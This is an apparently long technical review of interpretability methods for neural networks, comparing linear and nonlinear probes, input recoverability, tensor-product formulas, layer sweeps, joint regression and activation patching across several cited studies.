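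In the simplified table, a lower position indicates a country among texts that mention food, but a higher position does among the rest. Multiplying the position by 1 for texts with food and by −1 for the others removes this reversal. Since the sign of the position already indicates food, the result is the position's absolute value, which ranks texts in the same order as its square. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* applied this kind of multiplication to an axis fitted separately for texts with and without food, and a linear readout then reached an accuracy of 0.93.

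A prize-winning entry, *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission*, instead describes "country" as the distance from the centre of a plane. Texts with a country lie near the centre and the others farther out. The direction from the centre predicts food and sentiment with accuracies of 0.983 and 0.980, but "country" with only 0.463.

The entry's evidence for a plane comes from nonlinear probes that first compress the 64 numbers. Accuracy for "country" was 0.947 when they were compressed to one number and 0.973 when they were compressed to two. The food direction's score of 0.976 is an AUC, so it can't be compared with these accuracies, but it is slightly below the nonlinear probe's AUC of 0.987. One direction is nearly enough because a disc seen from the side looks like a line segment.

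The entry also checked the plane against the classifier. For each text, it calculated how the classifier's output for "country" would change with each of the 64 numbers, which requires neither labels nor a probe. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients. The overlap between their plane and the best probe's plane was 0.757, compared with 1 for identical planes and about 0.18 for random ones. Some less accurate probes, trained from other random starting points, found planes with an overlap of only about 0.33.

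Changing the activations gave further support for the plane. Moving activations for texts without a country toward the centre changed the classifier's answer 82.1% of the time, and moving those for texts with a country outward changed it 99.2% of the time. The other seven predictions changed in at most 1.2% of cases. The plane is therefore the best of the three descriptions of what this classifier does, and the squared food direction approximates it well.

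The linear and nonlinear probes disagree only at this layer. In *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, the linear probe's accuracy was 0.99 one layer earlier and 0.96 one layer later. The prize-winning entry traced the loss to the ReLU step. Just before ReLU, 53 of the 64 neurons encoded "country" linearly, but their values were negative for nearly every text, so ReLU set them to zero. The distance code was also present before ReLU and remained after it. The next layer turned distance back into a linear signal, using neurons that each respond on one side of a line across the plane.

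### Linear and nonlinear probes in ordinary models

BlueDot built this classifier to be unusual, and according to the prize-winning entry, its training may have penalized linear readability at that layer. In ordinary models, linear and nonlinear probes often agree. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared them at 19 layers of four audio-language models, using the same test procedure. The nonlinear probe's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probe's to 0.4 points above it, and was 1.0 point lower on average.

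The paper concludes that its linear probes decode nearly as much as any method could at these layers. This is plausible, but the negative differences are a reason for caution. A network with a hidden layer can approximate any linear probe, so when it scores 4.1 points lower, the fitting must be at fault. The same fitting problem could also keep it from finding information that is encoded nonlinearly.

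When a nonlinear probe is more accurate than a linear one, it may have memorized more. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear and nonlinear probes for the dictionary forms and grammatical endings of words, using Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. In English, the nonlinear probe's selectivity was usually similar or lower. The nonlinear probe was sometimes more accurate on dictionary forms, but the paper attributes much of this to memorization. In Turkish, however, the nonlinear probe had higher selectivity in several model families.

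The squared food direction did almost as well as the nonlinear probe on "country", even though it has no weights fitted to that label, so memorization is not a good explanation for the probe's performance. An explicit formula can therefore be used to check a more flexible decoder.

### How much of its input does a layer preserve?

Labels like "country" make it hard to know how much information a decoder should have found. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) uses the layer's own input as the target instead. It studies convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same filters to one small patch at a time. For example, one layer of ResNet50 turns each patch of 3 × 3 positions, with 128 numbers at each position (1,152 in total), into 128 numbers.

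Their main decoder is linear. From the layer's output z it predicts the patch

x̂ = Wz + c,

and ordinary least squares gives the best W and c directly. The wider decoders start from this solution and add the output of a small nonlinear network, whose hidden layer is 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as z. The score is R² on held-out patches, which Spiridonov and colleagues call recoverability.

As a control, they repeated the measurement with random weights on the same patches. They also trained some layers together with their decoders to reconstruct the patches. These layers nearly always scored higher than both the ordinary trained layers and the random ones, so the number of outputs was usually not the only thing limiting the other layers' scores.

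The experiments covered nine networks trained to classify photographs, with 40,000 patches for fitting each decoder and 8,000 for testing it. In seven of the networks, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. It fell less in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer.

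Compression predicted these scores more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression by dividing the number of directions that contain 98% of the variance in a layer's input by the layer's number of outputs. Layers with a ratio below 1 had an R² close to 1 at any depth. Four similar layers of ResNet50 had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and their R² values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. All four turn 1,152 numbers into 128, but the second layer's inputs vary along fewer directions.

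### What training adds

The difference between the trained and random weights shows what training contributes. To find out which properties of the weights matter, Spiridonov and colleagues also copied one property at a time from the trained layer to a random one. Any weight matrix can be described by pairs of input and output directions (its singular vectors) and a strength for each pair (its singular values). Activation sparsity is how often each output is zero. The table gives the average change in R² relative to random weights.

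| Network | All trained weights | Singular vectors only | Singular values only | Sparsity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | −0.029 | +0.029 | −0.025 | −0.068 |
| ResNet18 | +0.006 | +0.045 | −0.011 | −0.030 |
| ResNet50 | −0.003 | +0.035 | −0.021 | −0.022 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.043 | +0.019 | −0.017 | −0.044 |
| MobileNetV2 | −0.002 | +0.006 | −0.001 | −0.009 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | −0.006 | +0.024 | −0.017 | −0.027 |
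| AlexNet | −0.103 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.089 |
| DenseNet121 | −0.010 | +0.035 | −0.010 | −0.037 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.025 | −0.007 | −0.001 | −0.008 |

In eight of the nine networks, the trained weights preserved slightly less of the input than random ones. This is reasonable because a classifier can discard details that don't affect the label. But the averages can hide larger effects. In SqueezeNet, training raised R² by 0.167 in layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in layers with larger filters. A small total can also be the sum of opposing effects, since the trained directions usually helped and the other two properties always hurt.

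### Where the decoders disagree

Spiridonov and colleagues compared their decoders on 60 cases, covering four layers from each of five networks with trained, random and reconstruction-trained weights. The linear and widest decoders agreed in 18 of 20 comparisons on whether trained or random weights preserved more information. The size of the difference typically changed by 0.010 between decoders, so they treat effects below about 0.01 as too small to interpret. By that standard, training has no clear effect on the averages for ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet.

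The decoders agreed less about the amount of information. Making the decoder wider stopped helping in all 21 cases with a compression ratio below 1, but in only 44% of the other 39, so the published R² values for layers that compress their input are lower bounds. The researchers had set two standards for the decoders in advance, one for this levelling off and one for scores on shuffled targets, and the decoders met neither. The widest decoder had an average R² of 0.124 on shuffled targets, which is puzzling because nothing learned from shuffled pairs should help on held-out patches.

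Spiridonov and colleagues built small encoders for black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels to test the decoders against a known answer. There are only 512 such patches, so they could calculate exactly how much information an encoder's output carried about its input. They first had to add noise to the outputs. Without noise, every encoder would have preserved all the information about its input, because different patches almost always give different outputs, as different prompts do in Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem.

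The rank correlation between R² and the information preserved was 0.85 for the linear decoder, 0.90 for a wider one and 0.97 for the optimal decoder, which averages all possible patches, weighted by their probability given the output. These correlations are high but cover encoders of many widths and noise levels, some of which are easy to rank. The next table shows how often the encoder with more information also had the higher R², using only pairs with the same width, activation function and noise whose information differs by more than 0.1 bits.

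| Encoders compared | Linear decoder (%) | Wider decoder (%) | Optimal decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reconstruct, or random | 98.6 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Low-rank, or random | 85.4 | 92.4 | 96.2 |
| Orthogonal, or random | 75.0 | 83.6 | 91.4 |
| Trained to predict a label, or random | 67.8 | 76.6 | 90.1 |

The last row is the closest to the comparison in the nine networks, and in that row the linear decoder ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly. The finding that trained weights preserve less is therefore about what a linear decoder can recover, and is much weaker evidence about Shannon information.

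Even the optimal decoder ranked some pairs wrongly, because R² and information measure different things. Suppose an input has three independent Gaussian parts with variances of 100, 1 and 1. One encoder outputs the first part and another outputs the other two, each with added noise of variance 0.001. The first encoder allows an R² of 0.98 and the second only 0.02. But the information in each part is

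½ log₂(1 + variance / noise variance),

which gives 8.3 bits for the first encoder and 10.0 bits for the second. R² rewards a decoder for recovering whatever varies most, while information also counts the small parts.

This happened with realistic inputs too. Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the patches entering four layers of ResNet18 as Gaussian, which let them calculate both measures exactly. In three of the layers, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level, but in two of those three they had the higher R² when the noise was low.

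### Rebuilding a sentence from its full stop

The convolutional study compared decoders that all received the same layer outputs. McCoy and colleagues instead used a fixed decoder on language models and gave it either a real activation or a vector calculated by their DISCOVER method, which fits a tensor product formula to activations.

They chose the activation at the full stop because this is the first position where a model that reads from left to right has seen the whole sentence. They studied five layers in each of seven language models, including GPT-OSS, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3. For each layer, they trained a small transformer to write out the preceding text from the single vector at the full stop. An answer counted as correct only if every word was right.

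For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", these decoders were always right. For lists of three to five nouns, they were typically right more than 85% of the time. They were least accurate on sentences with varied structures, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", where they were typically right more than 50% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues then fitted their formula to the same activations and gave its vectors to the decoders, which had never been trained on vectors from the formula. The best formula for the varied sentences used bidirectional roles, which count the words on either side of each word. It did much better than one with grammatical roles, even when the researchers trained new decoders to write out a grammatical analysis. The activations at the full stop therefore seem to store mainly the order of the words.

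For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder rebuilt 71% of the varied sentences from real activations and 96% from the formula's approximations, even though it had trained only on real activations. If errors in different words were independent, these figures would correspond to about 96.6% and 99.6% accuracy per word in a ten-word sentence. A small loss of information about each word in the real activations could therefore explain the gap.

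### Two readings of the result

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the activations follow the formula only approximately. In their view, the decoder learned to use the structure that the formula describes, and it makes mistakes when noise in a real activation obscures that structure. The formula's vectors have the same structure without the noise. Because the decoder was trained only on real activations, they argue, it would not have learned to depend on this structure if the activations did not contain it.

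Two other results support the claim that the activations have this structure. When the researchers subtracted the formula's vector for one noun from a real activation and added its vector for another, the decoders usually wrote the new noun, with accuracy close to that on unedited activations. The formula also passed the unseen-pair test. In three of the models, it was right on 86% to 90% of examples with five unseen pairs, against a baseline of less than 1%.

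But comparing 71% with 96% is unfair, because the formula takes the true sentence as input. It can add a word's vector even when the real activation contains no usable trace of that word, much as bidirectional roles can include distinctions that a network does not encode.

An example shows how this could produce the same result. Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 if the subject is "cats" and −1 if it is "dogs", but in 30% of sentences the network fails to store the subject and the entry is 0. A decoder that uses the sign, and guesses when the entry is 0, is right 85% of the time. A formula fitted by least squares gives 0.7 for every sentence about cats and −0.7 for every sentence about dogs. The same decoder is always right on these values, even for sentences where the network failed to store the subject.

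Suppose instead that the network always stores the subject correctly, but a second entry varies for unrelated reasons and the decoder has wrongly learned to give it some weight. The formula replaces the second entry with its average, and the decoder again improves, but this time the activation already contained the answer. The decoder could have learned a real structure in either case. The cases differ in whether someone could remove the noise without already knowing the sentence.

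Researchers could test this by taking only a real activation, searching for the words and positions whose formula vector is closest to it, and passing that vector to the decoder. This would recover every subject in the example with the irrelevant second entry, but it would still have to guess in 30% of sentences in the example with missing subjects. If accuracy for GPT-OSS rose from 71% to nearly 96%, that would support McCoy and colleagues' interpretation. If it stayed near 71%, the formula's advantage would probably come from being given the sentence.

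The search could fail, so researchers should also train a stronger decoder on more real activations. If that decoder reached 96%, the words must have been recoverable. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem can't replace this test, because it doesn't show whether a decoder of reasonable size can extract the words.

### What the patterns of agreement imply

Two methods with equal scores may still have found different things. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe gives it a large weight but changing the activation along it has almost no effect on the model's behaviour. A probe with dead weight can be as accurate as one without. Equal scores are therefore evidence about what decoders can extract, and researchers have to compare directions and their effects on behaviour separately.

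The table lists the main patterns, with examples from this and earlier experiments.

| Pattern | Example | Most likely meaning | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logit lens fails and a linear probe succeeds | Ding and Zhang's made-up worlds | The target lies along a direction that does not match the output vocabulary | Whether later layers use that direction |
| A linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds | "Country" in the puzzle | The target is extractable, but not from a single weighted sum | Which formula describes the code, and how much the probe memorized |
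| Linear and nonlinear probes both succeed | The other seven features | A weighted sum is enough to extract the target | Whether training created the code |
| All the decoders tried fail | Zhang and Li's permutations within a class | The target is hard to extract or absent | Whether a stronger decoder would succeed |
| Trained and random weights give similar scores | Abdullah X's beliefs about hidden states | The input and the network's design explain most of the score | Whether another measure would detect what training changed |
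| Several formulas fit almost equally well | The axis, XOR and plane descriptions of "country" | The formulas nearly coincide on the available data | Which one holds where their predictions differ |
| Decoders rank two networks differently | Spiridonov and colleagues' small encoders | The networks preserve different parts of the input, or encode them differently | Which network preserves more Shannon information |
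| A decoder does better with a formula's vector than with the real activation | Full stops in GPT-OSS | The decoder uses structure that the formula captures | Whether the activation contains everything the formula adds |

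## What do recovery errors show about where information is?

The comparisons so far mostly kept the activations fixed and changed the decoder. Researchers also train the same kind of probe at many layers and token positions, and treat the place with the lowest recovery error as where the model holds the information. This can mislead, because a probe's error also depends on what else the vector contains and on which other quantities vary with the target.

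### Comparing layers

*Model Internal Sleuthing* uses probes to compare layers in 25 language models and six languages. The probes predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes identified dictionary forms with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers but were less accurate in deeper ones. In DeBERTa V3 Large, accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%, and in the Turkish models it fell from 95% to 25%. Accuracy for inflection stayed above 90% in every layer for most languages and between 85% and 92% for Turkish.

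The falling curve shows only that the word becomes harder to read with a linear probe in late layers. Those layers need not have lost the word, because under the conditions of Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, the vector at a word still determines all the text up to that point. It is unclear whether other probes would do better. The 2025 version of *Model Internal Sleuthing* concluded that later layers encode dictionary forms nonlinearly, but its evidence was mixed. One part describes a small neural network as more accurate than the linear probe, while another reports that the linear probe was 20 to 50 points more accurate. The network had only 64 hidden units for thousands of dictionary forms, which may have limited its accuracy. The abstract of the 2026 version describes word identity only as weakening with depth.

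Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, doesn't help much here. It was 40 to 60 points for inflection in most languages but close to zero for dictionary forms. The 2025 version takes the near-zero selectivity as a sign that models memorize words. A simpler explanation is that the control task is almost the same as the real one, because most words have only one dictionary form and so have one fixed label in both.

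The flat curve for inflection doesn't identify a location either. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a probe at layer 20 may succeed because of information that layer 1 added.

Probe accuracy can also drop at one layer and recover at a later one, as it did for "country" in BlueDot's text classifier. Each layer of that classifier receives only the previous layer's output, so the information must have passed through the layer where the linear probe failed. A drop at one token position of a transformer is harder to interpret, because attention could have brought the information back from an earlier position.

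### Probing what each layer adds

The layer where accuracy peaks may not be the one that computed the target. Suppose one direction in the stream already holds an unrelated number, b. Layer 3 adds the target, a, along the same direction. Layer 8 copies b from another token position and subtracts it, and layer 12 subtracts a. The table shows how well a linear probe on this direction can recover a when a and b are independent and have equal variance.

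| Layer | What it adds | R² from the running total | R² from the added output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −b | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | −a | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary layer sweep peaks at layer 8, which only removed interference. Probing each layer's added output, Δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ), correctly identifies layer 3, which wrote the target a. But layer 12, which erased the target by adding −a, gets the same score, because a linear probe can recover a from −a as easily as from a itself. A high score on the added output therefore shows only that the layer wrote something that depends on the target. The layer may have computed the target, copied it from another position, or erased it.

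Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used this method to look for abstract rules. They gave models word sequences that follow one of six patterns. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", for example, both follow ABBA. Each input contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. The researchers trained a linear probe on one set of words to identify the pattern from each layer's added output at the last word, then tested it on a set with no words in common. They trained a second probe to identify the last word.

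The probe for the pattern was most accurate in the middle layers, where the probe for the word did worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these layers turn information about particular words into information about rules. The change of vocabulary is a good control because a probe that had only learned which words go with which pattern would fail on new words.

However, a probe can do fairly well on this task without any information about the two complete examples. The first three words narrow the six patterns down to two. If they follow ABB, for instance, the full pattern is ABBA or ABBB. A probe could therefore reach 50% accuracy on a layer that encodes only how these three words match, well above the 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy above 50% would be better evidence that a layer's output also reflects the earlier examples.

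The word may still be present in the middle layers despite the dip there, because the residual stream still carries what earlier layers added to it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found a similar difference in the middle layers, where probes for dictionary forms did much worse on the output of the attention step than on the residual stream.

### Targets spread over several layers

A layer sweep tests one layer at a time, so it can miss information that a probe could get only by combining layers. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many more tokens a language model will write in its answer. Their main probe receives the vectors from all layers at one token position, joined into one long vector.

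They also trained a separate probe for each layer of Qwen3-4B as it answered grade-school mathematics questions. The average error was high in early layers, fell through the middle third of the network and levelled off at about 80 tokens in the upper third. The probe that received all layers did better than every single-layer probe.

Different layers may hold different parts of the answer. Suppose an early layer encodes how many words remain in the current sentence, and a later layer replaces this with the number of sentences still to come. Neither layer alone would be enough to predict the remaining length accurately, but both together might be. Or every layer may hold the same noisy estimate, and the probe on the joined layers may do better by averaging them. That probe also has dozens of times as many weights as a single-layer probe. Compressing the joined vector to the size of one layer's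 vector would show how much of the advantage comes from its larger size.

Merzouk and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used a nonlinear decoder, found layers 8 to 15 most informative about remaining length. They conclude that the best layer depends on the setup. Their own sweep covers only one model and one set of questions.

### What a token position adds

Some of a probe's error may be unavoidable at the token position it reads. Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe to predict the total length of an answer from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics questions, the probe's average error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always predicting the median length.

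The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to answers of different lengths. When the researchers generated ten answers to each question, the lengths differed from their median by an average of 30 to 35 tokens, depending on the calculation. Even a perfect decoder of the prompt's last vector would therefore have an error of about that size. A regression on the prompt's length and words, without activations, had an error of 50.5 tokens, about halfway between the probe's error and the median's.

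A low error at a later position doesn't show that the information arrived there, since an earlier position may already have contained it. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with a countdown, which took the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token the model wrote. For Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics questions, the countdown's average error was 44.0 tokens, while a probe applied at each new position had an error of 36.6. The probe could therefore use information from the later activations that the first estimate didn't reflect. But on a set of multiple-choice questions, the countdown's error was 123.3 and the probe's was 123.6, so the later positions added nothing the probe could use. The probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

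The probe's estimate can also rise in the middle of an answer. Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" 55 times, usually to correct itself, and the estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at that word. At comparable positions without "Wait", it fell by 0.7. The model may have revised its own estimate because it now had more work to do. But the probe may also have learned that "Wait" tends to come long before the end of an answer, in which case the word alone would cause the jump. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate these explanations. Researchers could compare the 55 cases, since a jump that depends only on the word should be no larger when more text follows.

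### Does a token encode the text before it?

McCoy and colleagues used DISCOVER, their method of fitting a tensor product formula to activations, to study what activations encode at different token positions. They first tested only full stops, then all the tokens that GPT-OSS processes in six tasks from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They compared formulas in which a token's activation encodes only that token with formulas in which it also encodes all earlier tokens. With a role scheme chosen for each task, the formulas that included earlier tokens came within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own accuracy.

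This shows that formula vectors containing the earlier tokens can replace the real activations with little effect on the answers, but not that every activation contains all the earlier tokens. The fit can set every earlier token's contribution to zero, which reduces the larger formula to the smaller one. The larger formula may also add a word that the real activation lacks, as in the experiments on full stops.

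The difference between the two kinds of formula is therefore more informative than the accuracy of the larger one. Suppose researchers replace each activation for "Two cats sleep" at one layer with a vector that encodes only the word at that position. A later attention step can still copy "Two" from the first position. If the model can no longer give the right answer, it probably relied on something that earlier layers had carried to "cats" or "sleep". If it still gives the right answer, that answer did not depend on having the earlier words at those positions, though they may have been present there.

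### Choosing positions with the Jacobian lens

Training a probe at every position takes a lot of computation, so Dimofte and colleagues looked for a way to predict where probes would succeed. In their maze experiments, the Jacobian lens was a poor classifier of the model's next move, so they used it instead to measure how strongly an activation relates to direction in general. They listed tokens connected with direction, including translations and arrows (446 tokens for GPT-OSS-20B), then added up the probabilities the lens gives these tokens and took the logarithm. They call the result loudness, and calculating it requires no labels.

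The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for the next move at positions chosen in three ways. The researchers trained these probes on random positions, so the training data was not biased towards loud ones. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Positions tested | GPT-OSS-20B (%) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loudest by the Jacobian lens | 75.1 | 43.2 |
| Loudest by the logit lens | 69.8 | 42.1 |
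| Random | 65.5 | 34.7 |

The loudest positions might be places where the model writes a word like "left". When Dimofte and colleagues removed all such words and the two tokens on either side of each, probes still did better at louder positions, but the logit lens no longer did for GPT-OSS-20B.

Another concern is that the labels were the model's own choices of move. The researchers therefore trained other probes to predict whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent, using labels taken from the maze itself. For GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 60% in the quietest tenth of positions to 91% in the loudest tenth. Loudness for words about the maze's layout, such as "wall", did not predict this accuracy, so loud positions are not just more informative about everything.

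Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. The loudest layer in GPT-OSS-20B was layer 15, but a linear probe did slightly better at layer 17. The probe's accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20, so picking a layer from the middle of the network would have worked about as well. The evidence also comes from one kind of maze and essentially one target. Dimofte and colleagues tried the contents of the maze's squares as a second target, but linear probes stayed near chance at every kind of position, so there were no differences in accuracy for loudness to predict.

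The comparison with punctuation shows that a probe can fail at a position because it uses the wrong direction for that position. Probes trained on the punctuation at the ends of sentences were 58.0% accurate there but only 48.9% accurate at the loudest position in each sentence. Probes trained on the loudest positions were 60.6% accurate there and 46.0% accurate at the punctuation. Someone who trained a probe at only one kind of position would have underestimated the information at the other.

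### False locations

The opposite mistake is to find a target where the network has not encoded it. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, studied this with artificial sentences whose structure they knew completely. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. Fixed rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, and five rounds of replacement produce 32 tokens. Every symbol has 32 possible values, and each value has eight rules. No pair can come from two different values, so the two tokens in a pair together determine the hidden symbol they replaced, called their parent.

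A single token typically narrows its parent's 32 possible values to about eight. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer on these sentences and found that linear probes recovered 11% to 23% of a parent's variance wherever the activations encoded its children. A researcher who didn't know that tokens are correlated with their parents might wrongly conclude that the network had partly computed the parent at all of these locations.

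The remedy is to reverse the regression and include all the variables at once:

h = Σ A_Z e_Z + ε.

The sum covers the 32 tokens and the 31 hidden symbols. For each variable Z, e_Z indicates which of the 32 values it has, and A_Z contains one activation vector per value. The remainder ε is the part of the activation that no such sum can explain. Cagnetta and Acevedo measure the strength of each variable's code as the share of the activation's variance that A_Z e_Z explains.

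A simpler case with ordinary numbers shows why this works. Suppose a child x and a parent p each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.4, and the activation is just h = x. A probe that predicts p from h has an R² of 0.16. A regression of h on both x and p gives

h = 1·x + 0·p,

so the parent's code is zero. In a joint regression, a variable gets credit only for the part of the activation that goes with its own separate variation, after the other variables have explained what they can.

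### A map of the tree

Cagnetta and Acevedo used the joint regression to map what the transformer encodes at each layer and position. The table shows the main codes at the first four positions and the eighth, with their shares of the activation's variance.

| Layer | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token 1 (100%) | Parent of tokens 1–2 (99%) | Token 3 (92%) | Parent of tokens 3–4 (95%) | Parent of tokens 7–8 (92%) |
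| 2 | Token 1 (100%) | Parent of tokens 1–2 (100%) | Parent of tokens 1–2 (49%), token 3 (34%) | Symbol above tokens 1–4 (99%) | Symbol above tokens 5–8 (79%) |
| 3 | Token 1 (100%) | Parent of tokens 1–2 (100%) | Parent of tokens 1–2 (41%), token 3 (34%) | Symbol above tokens 1–4 (99%) | Symbol above tokens 1–8 (83%) |

In these layers, a hidden symbol first appears strongly at the last token it covers, and each layer can add one more level of the tree. In layer 3, the symbol above tokens 1 to 8 still accounts for 71% of the variance at position 9 and 42% at position 10, but is gone by position 16. The pattern is less clear in deeper layers, where the remainder accounts for up to about half of the variance at many positions. These results come from one set of rules and one training run.

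A weak code can still be easy to read, as in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation. At some positions in layer 3, a linear probe could recover the symbol above tokens 1 to 8 almost perfectly, although the symbol's code explained less than about 10% of the variance. Someone who looked only for strong codes would miss it.

Probes can also succeed when the network hasn't learned a code. After two tokens there are only 256 possible inputs, while each activation has 768 entries. Even a random layer almost always maps these inputs to 256 linearly independent vectors, so a linear probe can assign them any labels. At later positions, random layers still allow partial recovery. The strength of a code is more informative here than a probe's score, since we wouldn't expect the parent to account for 99% of the variance in a random layer. For weaker codes, researchers would still need to compare the result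 with an untrained network.

### What the joint regression needs

The joint regression can only correct for variables it includes. If a researcher left x out of the simple example, the regression would give p a coefficient of 0.4 even though the activation contains only x. Cagnetta and Acevedo could include every hidden symbol in the artificial sentences because they had designed the rules. Nobody has a complete list of the variables behind ordinary text, so a code that remains after a joint regression may still belong to an omitted variable.

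The variables must also vary separately. In the artificial sentences, a parent depends on the combination of its children and cannot be written as a sum of one number for each child, so the regression can distinguish the parent from the children. If two variables always have the same value, the regression cannot determine how much each one contributes.

Merzouk and colleagues met this problem in two of their datasets, where the prompt asks the model to count up or down between zero and some number. That number determines the length of the answer, so a probe could succeed just by reading it from the prompt. Regression on these data can't show whether this happened, but testing the probe on other datasets can. Probes trained on the counting tasks beat the median prediction in only 2 of 28 such tests, both times when a probe trained on counting up was tested on counting down. Probes trained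 on ordinary questions succeeded in 29 of 44.

The failures show that a direction that recovers length almost perfectly in one dataset may be useless for finding it in another. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on counting down had an average error of 4 tokens on that task but 236 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 172 for the median prediction. The failures don't prove that the counting probes had found the number, because a model could encode length along different directions in different tasks.

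### How widely a code is spread

Information may be spread across many directions within one activation, or across many token positions. Probe accuracy is weak evidence of how widely it is spread. For example, *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that a single direction accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2 XL, while linear probes identified inflection with more than 90% accuracy. An activation's position along that one direction is unlikely to separate all the kinds of inflection that well, so the probes probably relied on the remaining 10% or less of the variance.

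Cagnetta and Acevedo measure how codes spread over token positions without a probe. They centre the activations at each position, rescale them to an average squared length of 1, and calculate the average dot product between activations a given number of tokens apart. This autocorrelation falls slowly with distance if a layer keeps the same code along the same direction for many tokens. In the transformer trained on artificial sentences, it fell in steps at the distances where hidden symbols stop applying. In layer 4, the codes that the tree predicted accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation.

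They then applied the measure to five language models. The true hidden variables of ordinary text are unknown, so they used features from sparse autoencoders and counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active. Both the length of these runs and the total autocorrelation generally increased with depth. Features that are active more often have longer runs by chance, so the researchers repeated the measurement with the token positions shuffled, which keeps each feature's frequency but destroys the order. With the positions shuffled, the increase in run length largely disappeared.

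Removing one long-lasting feature reduced the autocorrelation within its run by 3% to 13%, while removing an active but short-lived one reduced it by at most 0.7%. Much of this difference follows from how autocorrelation is defined, because subtracting a component that two vectors share makes their dot product smaller. The result confirms that long-lasting features contribute to the autocorrelation, but it doesn't show that the model depends on them at every position.

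The measure can also underestimate how long information lasts. Suppose a model encodes the topic of a paragraph along (1, 0) at one token and along (0, 1) at the next. A probe trained separately at each position could read the topic at both, but the dot product between the two codes is zero. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest comparing every entry of one activation with every entry of the other, which would detect codes that change direction. Codes seem to change direction in ordinary language models too, since the probes that worked on punctuation did not work at loud positions.

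## Does the model use the information where it was found?

Darade and Thorat, whose probes recovered the steps of an arithmetic formula from transformers with an R² of up to 1.00, also tested whether the transformers use those steps. The task was to find one digit of a number N in base B. A third input, D, gave the position of the digit, counting the last digit as 0. The textbook formula is

answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

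where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient N/Bᴰ is 6.25 and the answer is 6.

Three ten-layer transformers averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of N and B. At the token for D, linear probes recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. A regression directly on N, B and D reached only 0.25 for Bᴰ and 0.50 for the quotient. Probes on untrained networks also did well, in some cases almost as well as probes on the trained ones.

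These scores suggest that the network computes the quotient at the D token and that the output positions then read it from there. They can read the D token only through attention, so Darade and Thorat blocked that attention in some of the layers, a form of ablation (removing part of a computation). Blocking the first layer made no difference, but blocking the first two lowered accuracy to 73.08%, and blocking all ten lowered it to 32.06%. Blocking the last eight left accuracy at 91.04%, but blocking the second layer as well lowered it to 35.06%. The output positions therefore depend heavily on what they read in the second layer.

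The quotient is easiest to decode slightly later, but probes can already recover it that early. The ablations therefore can't show whether the output positions read the quotient or only D.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy activations from one run into the same place in the other, and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. If it does, the copied activations contained information that the model uses.

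In every layer, Darade and Thorat patched only what the output positions read from the D token. Each prompt had three donors, which differed from it in N, in B or in D. Suppose the prompt is N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, and the donor has N = 200. The donor's quotient is 12.5 and its answer is 12. If the output positions read the quotient from the D token, the patched network should output 12 instead of 6.

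When the donor differed only in N or only in B, the networks gave the original answer 100% of the time. When it differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time, which also shows that the patch worked. The output positions therefore take D from this token and ignore the quotient.

Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotient may be there as a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so processing that is useful at the output positions may also produce related quantities elsewhere.

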